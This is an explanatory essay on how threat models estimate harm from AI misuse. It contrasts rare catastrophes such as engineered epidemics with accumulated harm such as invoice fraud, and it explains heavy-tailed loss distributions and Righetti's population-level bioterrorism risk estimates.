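# Single catastrophes and accumulated harm in models of AI misuse

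## Two ways to model harm from AI misuse

AI misuse is intentionally using an AI system to do harm, such as stealing money, breaking into computers or making a weapon. The companies that build the most capable systems, and the governments that regulate them, need to estimate how much harm misuse could cause before they decide which safeguards to require. To do this they build threat models, which are structured accounts of how an AI capability could lead to harm, how likely that is and how large the harm would be. How they build a threat model depends a good deal on the kind of harm they have in mind.

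Suppose someone with a little scientific training uses an AI system as a tutor, makes a dangerous virus and releases it. Years may pass without an attempt, and any attempt may well fail, but one success could start an epidemic.

Suppose a gang writes to the accounts departments of thousands of firms, posing as their suppliers, and asks each firm to pay its next invoice into a new bank account. An AI system drafts the messages in each supplier's usual style and answers any questions. Most firms notice the fraud, but a few pay. Each payment matters little to anyone except the firm that made it. However, this gang and others keep doing this all year, and the losses add up.

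### What each model has to contain

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) sorts biological threat models by four choices a modeller has to make: who attacks, with what agent, how they get it and how it harms people. It then works through one combination, in which a person or a group of up to five makes an epidemic virus and releases it on purpose. Five of the model's six quantities concern whether an epidemic happens: the number of people with a given level of training, the share of them who could make the virus in a laboratory, the share whom the authorities would catch or stop, the share who would try in a given year, and the chance that a release grows into an epidemic. The sixth is the number of deaths if one does. Righetti counts an outbreak as an epidemic only if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years, so an attack that killed fifty would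 not count.

This is a single-event model, meaning a threat model in which the harm that matters comes from one rare, very large event.

The invoice frauds call for an aggregate model, which measures the total harm from many small events over a stated period. The modeller can start from the victims, because there are many of them to ask. In *Global Cybercrime Damages*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) treat the yearly total as a sum over types of crime. For each type, they multiply the number of potential victims by the share who fall victim in a year and by the average loss. For invoice fraud, that would mean multiplying the number of firms that pay invoices by the share that pay a false one and by the average false payment. The model has to state its period, because the total can't be interpreted without one, and specify which losses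 it counts. The report includes stolen money, the cost of cleaning up and spending on defence. It leaves out lost revenue, damaged reputations and reduced trust in online services, which are harder to quantify.

Some writers prefer the term "risk model". Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, points out that "threat" implies an attacker, and some AI risks have none. Misuse always involves an attacker, so either term works here. Chin's outline for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons has only three parts: a hazard (an AI model with the relevant capability), an event (someone releases the agent) and a consequence (mass injury and death). An outline of the invoice frauds would need the same three parts, but with many events instead of one.

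### Baseline, uplift and thresholds

Epidemics and fraud predate language models, so a threat model needs a baseline, which is the harm that would occur without the AI system in question, and an estimate of uplift, which is how much access to the system increases attempts, success or harm over that baseline. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) estimate every quantity in their cybercrime models twice. They first estimate it for attackers who use little or no AI, using historical rates and incident reports, and then ask experts how it would change if the attackers had a system of a given ability.

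The amount of harm attributed to a new AI model depends on the baseline. A comparison with a world that has no AI attributes to the new model all the harm that older models already made possible. The same model may add rather little to what criminals can do with the tools they have today.

A second ambiguity is whether "uplift" means an increase in capability or in harm. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) defines "harmful capability uplift" as the advantage that a determined user gains from a model over existing documents, search engines and ordinary software. This is an increase in what a person can do, which researchers can test in an experiment. It leads to more harm only if the person also tries, succeeds and hurts somebody. Researchers need a threat model to connect the increase in capability to harm.

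Thresholds come in the same two kinds. A severity threshold is the amount of harm at which a law or company policy starts to treat a risk as catastrophic or severe. For example, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) gave more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss as marks of a catastrophe when they asked 272 experts to rate AI risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. A capability threshold is a level of model ability, such as being able to coach a novice through difficult laboratory work, at which a company's policy requires added safeguards. For biology, companies mostly use capability thresholds, according to *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) by the Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry's safety body. The Forum acknowledges that these thresholds measure risk less directly than a numerical limit on likelihood or severity would.

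Murray and colleagues argue that capabilities are only the source of the risk, and that testing them leaves out what attackers want, whom they target and how the harm comes about. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that the same model may cross one company's threshold, defined by capability, while staying below another's, defined by expected harm.

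### The formula

Expected harm is the average harm over a period. For one type of attack, Anterola and colleagues calculate it as a product of three terms:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

or E = N × P × h. To find what AI adds, they work out the product with AI (N′, P′, h′) and without it (N, P, h), subtract, and sum over all types of attack:

added harm = Σ (N′ × P′ × h′ − N × P × h)

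Each term can be broken down further. Murray and colleagues split the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes, because AI might attract new criminals or let existing ones work faster. If an attack has several steps that must all succeed, its chance of success is the product of the steps' probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. If either of two routes is enough, the chance of success is the probability that at least one works. For example, an intruder who can get into a network through either a deceptive email (probability p) or a software flaw (probability q) gets in with probability 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q), provided that the two chances are independent.

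The result also depends on the release condition, or how people get access to a model. Anterola and colleagues multiply the AI-enabled harm by a factor that is 1 for a public service, below 1 if only vetted users have access, and can be above 1 for open weights, which anyone can download, alter and strip of safeguards. They present this single multiplier as a simplification.

Single-event and aggregate models can both use the formula, but the product is large mainly because of the harm per success in the first and the number of attempts in the second. In the virus case, attempts are few and unlikely to succeed, but a success would do enormous harm. In the invoice case, each message is unlikely to work and would do only modest harm if it did, but a very large number are sent.

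"Weight" here means the size of a term, and AI can also affect the terms with less weight. Because the terms are multiplied, doubling any one of them doubles expected harm. If AI raised all three by a tenth, expected harm would rise by a third (1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 ≈ 1.33). In the scenario that Righetti treats as central, AI leaves the death toll of an epidemic unchanged but increases the number of people who could cause one and makes some of them readier to try. Anterola and colleagues likewise hold harm per success fixed in their main cyber calculations, where AI adds attempts and, for some types of attack, improves the odds of success. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the companion paper to Murray and colleagues, presents nine cybercrime models. No single factor drives the uplift across them, and AI helps with both the quantity and the quality of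 attacks. The paper warns against using its exact numbers for decisions, but this finding is reason enough not to assume in advance that AI will bring more frauds without also bringing larger ones.

Lukosiute and colleagues propose multiplying the current yearly damage from cybercrime by the percentage by which AI increases it. Only the aggregate model allows this shortcut, which works, at least in theory, because cybercrime has a yearly total to multiply. Engineered epidemics have no comparable record, so the modeller has to build the baseline from probabilities.

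### Domain and structure

Since the standard examples are a virus and a fraud, it is easy to let biology stand for catastrophe and cyber for accumulation. These are separate matters. The domain is the field from which the attacker's means come. The structure of the harm is whether it arrives in one event or in many. Either domain can go with either structure:

| | One event | Many events over a period |
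|---|---|---|
| Biology | A released pathogen starts an epidemic | Repeated small poisonings, for instance with ricin |
| Cyber | A worm destroys data around the world, or an attack blacks out a large power grid | Invoice frauds, ransomware and other everyday cybercrime |

An epidemic has a great many victims, and so has a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Each still counts as one event, because all the harm runs back to a single act; had that release failed, none of it would have followed. Invoice frauds do not hang together in this way. If the police arrest one gang, the others carry on. (There are awkward cases in between, such as a thousand gangs that all rely on the same stolen tool.)

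Researchers have begun to model single cyber catastrophes as well. In GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, John Halstead and Luca Righetti break down the risk from worms that damage data into attackers' capability, their willingness to attack, and the damage that would result. This structure is much closer to Righetti's model of an epidemic than to any tally of frauds, although worms and frauds both count as "cyber". GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page also lists a study by Matthew van der Merwe of a catastrophic attack on the US power grid.

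Repeated small poisonings are the least familiar of the four. Righetti's list of cases includes a jihadist who produced ricin, a plant toxin, for use in a small explosive, and the Rhodesian chemical and biological warfare programme, which killed hundreds of African nationalists in the 1970s. The epidemic model could not include such attacks because toxins do not spread from person to person. An aggregate model could easily include them by multiplying attempted poisonings per year by the chance of success and the deaths per success. If AI made poisoning easier, deaths would accumulate much as fraud losses do, but a biological threat model that covered only epidemics would not count them.

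Common risk categories can blur the distinction. One of the 24 risks in the survey by Saeri and colleagues covers "cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm", so experts have to give malware and bioweapons a single severity rating.

### How the question arose

The first company safety policies focused on catastrophes. Lukosiute and colleagues note that the policies OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2023 referred to losses on the order of hundreds of billions of dollars. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) still describes such policies as addressing "high-severity or extreme risks". One policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), covers only catastrophic outcomes that are also "instantaneous or irremediable".

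The misuse that people reported was mostly ordinary crime. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which draws on model tests, incident records and expert opinion, finds strong evidence of fraud and cyberattacks, and notes that biological and other catastrophic risks have not shown up in frequent incidents in the same way. One of its sources, a monitor that the OECD compiles from news stories, lists about 2,700 AI incidents and hazards for 2024 and about 4,600 for 2025. These counts cover much besides crime and depend on what journalists choose to report. They are also a poor guide to rare events, because one would expect a run of years without an engineered epidemic even if the risk were serious.

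In March 2026 Lukosiute and colleagues argued that company policies focus on sudden, irreversible harm and that "this framing may create a blind spot", because cybercrime does its harm through many scattered incidents. They estimated that cybercrime already costs around $500 billion a year. A modest percentage increase could therefore add as much damage as some policies require for a catastrophe, even if no single incident met the criteria of such a policy.

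Lukosiute and colleagues do not conclude that cybercrime is a catastrophic risk, and there is a case for focusing on single catastrophes. Banks, police and software firms can watch frequent small harms grow and respond to them, and AI strengthens defenders as well as attackers. The World Internet Conference accordingly recommends rapid response where harm is frequent but local, and reserves testing before release for harm that may be widespread and hard to undo. This approach works only if someone can see the small harms increasing. Lukosiute and colleagues doubt that yearly cybercrime totals can show what AI has added, because victims report too little and definitions change too often.

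## Heavy tails and why equal averages can hide different risks

Expected harm is an average, so two threats can have the same expected harm and still behave quite differently from year to year. Take two invented programmes of misuse. In Programme A, criminals commit about a million frauds a year, and each costs the victim $10,000. In Programme B, there is a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a single event that costs $10 trillion. The averages are equal:

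A: 1,000,000 × $10,000 = $10 billion a year

B: 1/1,000 × $10 trillion = $10 billion a year

### The spread around the average

The standard deviation measures how far a typical year falls from the average. We assume for now that the frauds in Programme A are independent, meaning that one fraud makes no other more or less likely. The yearly number then follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events, and its standard deviation is the square root of its average. With an average of a million frauds a year, the standard deviation is 1,000 frauds, or $10 million at $10,000 each. That is 0.1 per cent of the average yearly total. In about 19 years out of 20, the frauds would cost between $9.98 billion and $10.02 billion.

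For an event with probability p and cost L, the standard deviation of the cost is L × √(p(1 − p)). In Programme B this is $10 trillion × √(0.001 × 0.999), or about $316 billion, roughly 30,000 times the figure for Programme A. Almost every year in Programme B costs nothing, but about one in a thousand costs $10 trillion, which is a thousand times the $10 billion average.

The chance that 30 years pass without an event is 0.999³⁰, or about 97%. A researcher who estimates the yearly harm by averaging losses over 30 years will therefore get zero about 97% of the time. In the other 3% of cases, at least one event has happened, and the estimate is $333 billion or more, over thirty times too high. No 30-year record can give the right answer, and the researcher would need almost 700 years of records to have an even chance of seeing an event.

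The same difficulty affects estimates of uplift. If AI raised both risks by a tenth, it would add $1 billion a year to the expected harm of each. In Programme A, the total would rise by a hundred standard deviations, and anyone with complete records would notice within a year. In Programme B, the chance of going 30 years without a catastrophe would fall from 97.0% to 96.8%. Real fraud records are far from complete. Better surveys would fill some of the gaps, but they can't help with Programme B because there is usually no catastrophe to survey.

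Programme A's yearly losses are steady largely because the frauds are assumed to be independent. Suppose instead that many gangs rely on the same stolen tool, which works in half of all years. There are 1.5 million frauds in the years when it works and half a million in the years when it doesn't. The average loss is still $10 billion a year, but the standard deviation rises to $5 billion, five hundred times what it was.

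### Power laws

Programme B is easy to analyse because its event has only one possible size. Epidemics, terrorist attacks and data breaches come in all sizes, so their risk depends on how quickly they become rarer as they get larger. Human heights become rare very quickly above the average. If Americans' heights instead followed a power law with roughly the same average, about 10,000 people would be as tall as a giraffe and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building, according to *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007).

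Under a power law, multiplying the size of an event by some factor always divides its probability by the same amount, however large the event already is. The simplest version is the Pareto distribution:

P(X ≥ x) = (u/x)^α, for x ≥ u

Here X is the size of an event, u is the smallest size to which the formula applies, and α is the exponent. A smaller exponent means a heavier tail. An event at least ten times as large is about one twenty-fifth as likely when α is 1.4, and about a fifth as likely when α is 0.7.

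If α is greater than 1, the mean of the distribution is αu/(α − 1), which is 2u for α = 2, 3.5u for α = 1.4, and 11u for α = 1.1. If α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite.

We can see why by sorting the possible events into bands, each covering sizes ten times those in the band before. From one band to the next, events become 10 times larger and 10^α times rarer, so the band's contribution to the mean changes by a factor of 10^(1 − α). If α is above 1, each band adds less than the one before, and the mean is finite. If α is exactly 1, every band adds the same amount, and the mean is infinite because there is no last band. If α is 0.7, the mean is also infinite, and each band adds about twice as much as the one before. The variance depends on the squares of the sizes and is infinite whenever α is 2 or less.

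Any actual record has a finite average because it contains a finite number of finite events, but when α is below 1 this average never settles as the record grows. Both the largest event and the sum of all events tend to grow in proportion to n^(1/α), where n is the number of events, so the average grows in proportion to n^(1/α − 1). With α = 0.7, a record ten times as long would typically have an average about 2.7 times as high. Someone with a short record will usually underestimate the risk until a huge event sharply raises the estimate. An exponent slightly above 1 causes much the same problem in practice, because the mean exists but the average of a sample may take an extremely long time to approach it.

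The log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the sizes follow a bell curve, is also heavy-tailed. It can look almost the same as a power law over a wide range of sizes, but its mean is always finite. Much of the debate about the data below is over which of the two fits better.

### Epidemics

*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) compiles the death tolls of 72 epidemics, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to the first months of COVID-19. The median death toll was 76,000 and the mean was 4.9 million. The Black Death caused about 39% of all the deaths, and together with the plague of Justinian and the 1918 influenza it caused nearly three-quarters.

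Cirillo and Taleb fitted a distribution with a power-law tail to the epidemics that killed more than about 200,000 people, roughly a third of their list. They got an exponent of about 0.62, and any exponent below 1 implies an infinite mean. To check whether unreliable historical records could explain this result, they made 10,000 copies of the data with each death toll changed by up to 20% either way, and another 10,000 with a few epidemics left out. The exponent stayed below 1 throughout the first test, and the second consistently implied an infinite mean. The estimate is still rough, since an exponent of 1.7, which would give a finite mean, is only about two standard errors away. Cirillo and Taleb concede that more data might make the mean finite.

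The mean number of deaths can't be infinite, because an epidemic can't kill more people than there are. Cirillo and Taleb build in this limit with a change of scale. They replace each death toll with a number that is almost identical for every epidemic on record but goes to infinity as the toll approaches the world population, which they take as 7.7 billion. They fit the power law on the new scale and convert back. This gives a finite average, which they call the "shadow mean". For epidemics above the 200,000 threshold, it is 20.1 million deaths, while the plain average of the recorded death tolls is 13.9 million.

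A cap makes the mean finite, but the mean then depends on the cap. For a Pareto tail with α below 1 in which no event can exceed H, and any larger value counts as H, the mean is

u × [1 + ((H/u)^(1 − α) − 1)/(1 − α)]

With u = 200,000, α = 0.62 and H = 7.7 billion, the mean is about 29 million deaths. This differs from 20.1 million because the fitted curve is not a pure Pareto. Doubling the cap H raises the mean to nearly 38 million, even though the death toll of the worst epidemic on record was less than 2% of the original cap. Much of the expected harm therefore comes from events far larger than any in the data.

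*Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (Corral, 2020) disputes that the data show a power law, and *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (Corral, 2020) develops the case. A log-normal fits all 72 epidemics well, whereas the power law fits only above a cut-off of about 33,000 deaths. Corral also simulated sets of 72 epidemics from the log-normal and applied Cirillo and Taleb's graphical tests to them. The simulated data looked just like the real data, even though a log-normal has a finite mean. In Corral's fits, the power-law exponent also rises with the cut-off, from 0.34 above 33,000 deaths to 0.45 above 360,000, and it passes 1 for the very largest epidemics. A log-normal would produce this kind of drift, whereas a true power law has the same exponent throughout its tail.

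Corral also objects that the list contains only one epidemic between 735 and 1485, the Black Death, but about one every two years after 2000. A single history of epidemics in Spain includes ten that the list omits, each with more than 10,000 deaths. Leaving out entries at random, as Cirillo and Taleb did, can't correct for a list that was already biased towards famous disasters.

The objections weaken the claim of an infinite mean, but epidemics remain almost as alarming. As an exercise, Corral calculated the expected final toll of an epidemic that has already killed a million people. The average of the 18 historical cases is 21 million. The fitted log-normal gives 109 million, and a power law with an exponent below 1 gives infinity. Corral calls the log-normal figure exaggerated and concludes that such results may depend more on the choice of model than on the data. That seems right, and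 it applies to any average death toll quoted for a future pandemic.

The way disease spreads also gives reason to expect heavy tails. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, points out that an epidemic's growth rate can have a thin tail while its death toll has a very heavy one. Suppose that deaths after time t equal e^(rt), and that the chance that the growth rate r exceeds s is e^(−ks) for some constant k. The chance of more than x deaths is then the chance that r exceeds (ln x)/t, which is x^(−k/t). This is a power law, even though extreme growth rates are exponentially rare. Corral gets a power law with an exponent of one half from a simple model of contagion in which people respond to a large outbreak until each case infects about one other person. Corral accepts that such theory makes a power law plausible, but not that it can replace evidence.

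A larger dataset gives a similar exponent for a different quantity. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) studied 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945, of which 182 had known durations and death tolls. They measured intensity, defined as deaths per year divided by the world population, and found an exponent of 0.71. They needed no cap because intensity has no upper limit. An epidemic that killed everyone in six months would have twice the intensity of one that took a year. Because intensity depends on duration as well as deaths, their exponent can't be used directly to calculate total deaths.

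Marani and colleagues also found that the number of epidemics per year varied ninefold over the centuries, while the distribution of intensities stayed the same. Combining that distribution with the number of outbreaks between 2000 and 2019, they estimate that an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza should occur about once in 880 years. Their original estimate was 400 years, which *Correction for Marani et al.* (2023) revised while leaving the exponent at 0.71. Estimating risk therefore requires estimating the rate of events as well as the distribution of their sizes.

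All of this concerns natural epidemics. An attacker who chose a pathogen for its effects might produce a different distribution of sizes.

### Terrorist attacks

Records of terrorism are much fuller. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch used a database that includes 9,101 deadly attacks since 1968, which killed an average of 4.35 people each. For attacks with at least 12 deaths, they found a power law with an exponent of 1.38. (They report 2.38, the exponent of the probability density, which is always one higher than the exponent used here.) A distribution with that exponent has a finite mean and an infinite variance. The destruction of the World Trade Center, the worst attack in the database, accounts for about 7% of the deaths, far below the Black Death's share of deaths from epidemics.

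That share depends on what counts as one event. The database counts the attacks of 11 September 2001 as three events, one for each place where people died, although one group planned them all.

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, asked whether an attack as large as September 11 was an outlier. They took 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007 and removed September 11. They drew random samples from the remaining attacks, fitted a tail distribution to each sample and calculated the chance of at least one attack as large as September 11. Averaged over many samples, the chance was between 11% and 35% for the whole period. The September 11 attack was nearly six times as deadly as any other, which made it unusual but still consistent with the pattern of smaller attacks.

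Clauset and Woodard's power law again had an exponent of about 1.4, but their tests could not distinguish it from a log-normal distribution, which the 2007 study had rejected. Clauset and Woodard also treated attacks as independent draws from one worldwide process. In an *Editorial* introducing the article, Paddock (2013) reports that several statisticians questioned this assumption, and the 2007 study had found that severe attacks were correlated in time. Clauset (2009) reports in *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* that the power law holds within each type of weapon and level of economic development, but not within each region or tactic.

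Extending this curve to pandemics would be a mistake. Taken at face value, the 2007 fit implies that attacks killing a million people occur at a rate of about 2 in a million per year. But the record consists largely of attacks with weapons such as guns and explosives, which harm only people nearby. A disease that passes from person to person is not limited in this way, so the rarity of enormous bombings is very weak evidence about the risk of a pandemic.

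### Cyber losses

Cybercrime has heavy tails, which complicates the contrast between the two kinds of threat model. In *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, Maillart and Sornette (2008) analysed 956 incidents, mostly in the United States, in which organisations lost personal data between 2000 and 2008. For incidents involving more than about 70,000 people's data, they found a power law with an exponent of 0.7 ± 0.1, about the same as the estimates for epidemics.

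| Record | What it measures | Number of events | Exponent (α) | Chance that an event in the tail is followed in size by one at least ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemics since 429 BC (Cirillo and Taleb) | Deaths | 72 | 0.62 | 24% |
| Epidemics, 1600–1945 (Marani and colleagues) | Deaths per year per head of world population | 395 | 0.71 | 19% |
| Terrorist attacks, 1968–2006 (Clauset and colleagues) | Deaths | 9,101 | 1.38 | 4% |
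| Terrorist attacks, 1968–2007 (Clauset and Woodard) | Deaths | 13,274 | 1.4 | 4% |
| Data breaches, 2000–2008 (Maillart and Sornette) | People whose data were lost | 956 | 0.7 | 20% |

Maillart and Sornette found the same distribution in companies, universities, government agencies and medical institutions. It also stayed stable while the number of incidents rose steeply until mid-2006 and then levelled off. With an exponent of 0.7, the total number of stolen identities should grow roughly as time to the power 1.4, even if the number of incidents per year stays constant, because a longer period gives more chances for an enormous breach. They write that "the few largest events in the catalog" control such a total.

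Other researchers have used log-normal distributions to describe breaches, as they have for epidemics. *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* (2021), a study of cyber insurance, reports that a log-normal distribution or a skewed variant of it can describe the size of breaches. It reports a negative binomial distribution for the number of breaches, which allows more variation than a Poisson distribution with the same average. Counts show this extra variation when breaches come in clusters or when the underlying rate changes.

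These figures count people, not money, and the two can differ greatly. A thief who takes 90 million card numbers, about the number exposed in the largest breach in Maillart and Sornette's data, can't defraud 90 million people. The size of a breach is also capped, as it is for epidemics, because an organisation can lose only the records it holds. Maillart and Sornette found that the largest breaches grow somewhat faster than in proportion to the organisation's size.

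Cybercrime looks much less concentrated when measured in money. Lukosiute and colleagues note that, even on conservative estimates, its annual cost is about ten times that of any single incident so far. They give the example of WannaCry, a ransomware worm that caused at most $10 billion of damage in 2017, or about 2% of their central estimate for one year of cybercrime. Many modest losses therefore seem to make up most of the total, though a few decades of data can't rule out a much larger worm than WannaCry or NotPetya.

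Both kinds of threat therefore have heavy tails, and they differ in degree, partly in how many events occur and partly in how dependent the losses are on one another. Cybercrime incidents are so frequent that most of the possible sizes occur every year, while a century may bring only a handful of great epidemics. *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* describes cyber losses as "tail-dependent", meaning that extreme losses tend to occur together. If thousands of firms run the same software, one flaw can expose all of them at once, and a year's cybercrime losses begin to resemble the losses from a single event.

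### How insurers combine frequency and size

Insurers have a standard model that can hold both programmes. It treats the total loss over a period as a random number of events, each of random size:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

N(t) is the number of events up to time t, and each Z is the loss from one event. If the number of events follows a Poisson process with an average rate of λ per year, and the losses are independent of one another and of the number of events, the total loss is a compound Poisson process. Over one year, the total loss has mean λ × E[Z] and variance λ × E[Z²], where E means the average over all possible losses.

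Programme A has λ = 1,000,000 and Z = $10,000. Programme B has λ = 0.001 and Z = $10 trillion. The model allows more than one catastrophe in a year, but the chance is negligible. The formulas give the same mean for both programmes and standard deviations of $10 million for A and $316 billion for B, as before. Expected harm uses only the first formula. The second squares the loss, so it gives large events far more weight.

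If one fraud in a thousand in Programme A cost $5 million and the rest cost just over $5,000 each, the average would still be $10,000, but the large frauds would account for half of all losses. Yet the standard deviation of the yearly total would be only about $158 million, or 1.6% of the mean, because there would be about a thousand large frauds every year. An aggregate model can still work well when losses are very unequal, as long as events are numerous, independent and limited in size. If losses followed a power law with an exponent below 1 and no effective cap, adding more of them would not make the average loss any steadier.

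AI could change either the rate of events or the distribution of their sizes. A change in the distribution is harder to see than a rise in the rate, and it may matter more. If the exponent fell from 1.4 to 1.2, the median event would grow by 9% but the mean would grow by 71%, so a study of typical incidents could miss most of the change.

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) apply the insurer's model to catastrophes from advanced AI. Their main worry is that nobody can write down the distribution of Z without some idea of what could go wrong, and many AI catastrophes may be ones that no analyst has thought of. They divide possible events into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has imagined yet. Estimates based only on past events encourage the belief that nothing worse can happen, which they call the "Lucretius problem",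 following Taleb.

The proposed remedy is to have one team write detailed scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. An agency then combines these estimates with evidence from real events, publishes the result and commissions the next scenario. The proposal is based on an exercise in which the US government asks insurers how much they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. No such attack has happened, but the scenario is specific enough for an insurer to add up the losses from damaged buildings, closed businesses and medical bills.

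Carpenter and colleagues extend the compound Poisson process by adding a steady trend and small continuous fluctuations to the sudden jumps. This suits the comparison between the two programmes, because the accumulated harm of something like Programme A could go into the trend and catastrophes into the jumps. Each category of catastrophe, such as an engineered pathogen or the failure of a power grid, can have its own rate and distribution of losses.

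The simplest version of the model uses an exponential distribution for loss sizes, which would be a dangerous choice for epidemics or terrorism. The chance of a loss at least ten times the average is about 1 in 22,000 under an exponential distribution, but about 1 in 145 under a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.4. The general version allows other distributions but requires the mean loss and higher averages, such as the mean squared loss, to be finite. A power law with no cap fails this condition. With an exponent of 1.4, the mean squared loss is infinite, and with an exponent of 0.62, the mean loss is infinite too. An analyst who used the model for epidemics would have to set a cap first, and the expected loss would depend on the cap chosen.

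## Estimating the risk of a rare biological catastrophe

No terrorist has yet started an epidemic on purpose, so Righetti has to estimate each of the model's six quantities separately, using whatever evidence is relevant to it. The attackers in the model act without direction from a state or terrorist organisation.

### From a population to a death toll

The calculation starts with the number of people who have some relevant training and could afford the equipment. Righetti counts three groups separately because their skill varies so much. About 2,600 people earn a doctorate in laboratory biology in the United States each year. Righetti multiplies this by 16 years of graduates, by the 60% who could pay, and by 3.5 to include the rest of the world, which gives roughly 90,000. Righetti raises the figure to 150,000 after comparing it with private sources. Similar calculations give 20 million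 people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering and 200 million others.

The next quantity is the share of each group who could make a known virus in a working laboratory if nobody interfered. Some experts told Righetti that even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle outside their own specialty, while others said that most novices could manage with online courses. Righetti estimates 20% for the biologists (range 5–50%) and 1% for the graduates (range 0.1–4%).

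These rates depend on how long people keep trying. Righetti looked at how long past attackers spent preparing and, as a rough check, at how long people stick to diets, gym memberships and New Year's resolutions. Of those who would work for one month, about a third would work for three months and 4% for two years. Survey answers imply that 85% of the graduates' overall chance of success comes from people who would work for six months or more.

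Someone who can do the laboratory work must still get materials, set up a laboratory and avoid the police. Righetti brackets the success rate with some unlikely comparisons. Of 32 plots to kill an American president since the Second World War, two injured their target, while 18 of 23 elaborate robberies succeeded. The estimates are 65% for the biologists and 26% for everyone else. They are higher than they would be for a typical terrorist, because anyone who has got this far is probably unusually able. (The report's summary labels these figures as the share who fail, but the calculation treats them as the share who succeed. It also gives 33% and 50% for the graduates in other places; 26% comes closest to reproducing its totals.)

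The share of people who would attempt an attack in a given year is the hardest number to estimate. Past cases of people who sought biological weapons suggest about 0.01 attempts per million graduates per year. Plots against presidents, which Righetti uses as a stand-in for rare and extreme violence, suggest 0.1. Righetti chooses 0.03 for the graduates and ten times that for the biologists, who are more likely to think of such an attack and to expect it to work. Public records may miss most attempts. They show about one ricin incident every three years in the United States, but some experts told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend a ricin attack.

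A released virus may also fail to spread. Righetti multiplies a 40% chance that at least one known design could cause an epidemic by a 50% chance that the attacker picks such a design and an 80% chance that the virus then spreads. The product is 16%, which Righetti rounds to 20%.

Righetti bases the estimate of deaths on natural epidemics, using an average of 2.5 million and a range of 100,000 to 10 million. The average is sensitive to rare, extremely deadly epidemics. Most of the sources Righetti compares imply between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths per epidemic, but excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers that range to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

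The table shows the central values for the first four quantities. The arrows show what changes in the AI scenario described below, and the last row is the product of the rows above it.

| | Biologists with doctorates | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could make the virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.05% → 1% |
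| Share of those who overcome practical obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Attempts per million capable people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Releases per 1,000 years | 5.9 → 11.7 | 1.6 → 34.3 | 0.3 → 10.4 |

Without AI, the three groups together make about 7.7 releases per 1,000 years. If one in five releases starts an epidemic, the chance of an epidemic is about 0.15% a year. Righetti reports the same figure, with a 90% range of 0.02% to 1.4%. About three-quarters of the risk comes from the biologists, although they make up less than a thousandth of the people in the model.

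Multiplying 0.15% by 2.5 million gives about 3,800 deaths a year. Righetti reports 2,000, with a 90% range of 146 to 35,000. The two figures differ because Righetti drew a random value for every quantity from its range, repeated this 100,000 times, and reported the median result. Expected harm is the mean, which the long upper tail pulls above the median. A log-normal curve with the same 90% range has a mean of about 9,000, so Righetti's ranges probably imply an expected number of deaths several times the reported 2,000.

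### What AI adds

In Righetti's central scenario, AI adds ten percentage points to the share of graduates in a randomised trial who can make an influenza virus, and it helps them write attack plans that a panel of security experts would rate as satisfactory. Righetti estimates that the number of capable people would then rise from 89,000 to 981,000 and the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.05%. Expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, with a range of about 1,000 to 305,000. At the US government figure Righetti uses, $8.75 million per life, the extra 12,000 deaths are equivalent to about $100 billion. These estimates assume no new safeguards.

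Risk rises less than the number of capable people does, because most of the newly capable are graduates and others, who are much less likely to try than the biologists. The graduates still replace the biologists as the main source of risk, accounting for about 60% of it.

The trial would directly measure only one of the changes behind the increase in the table, the graduates' laboratory success. If only that changes, from 1% to 11%, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 0.47%. Righetti assumes that a system this capable would also help the biologists and the others, which raises the chance to 0.68%, and that better odds would tempt twice as many graduates and others to try, which raises it to 1.1%. The trial would provide only indirect evidence about these two assumptions.

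A more severe scenario adds AI that can help find new viruses capable of causing an epidemic. The yearly chance rises only a little further, to 1.3%, but expected deaths reach 52,000 because Righetti also raises the average toll from 2.5 million to 10 million.

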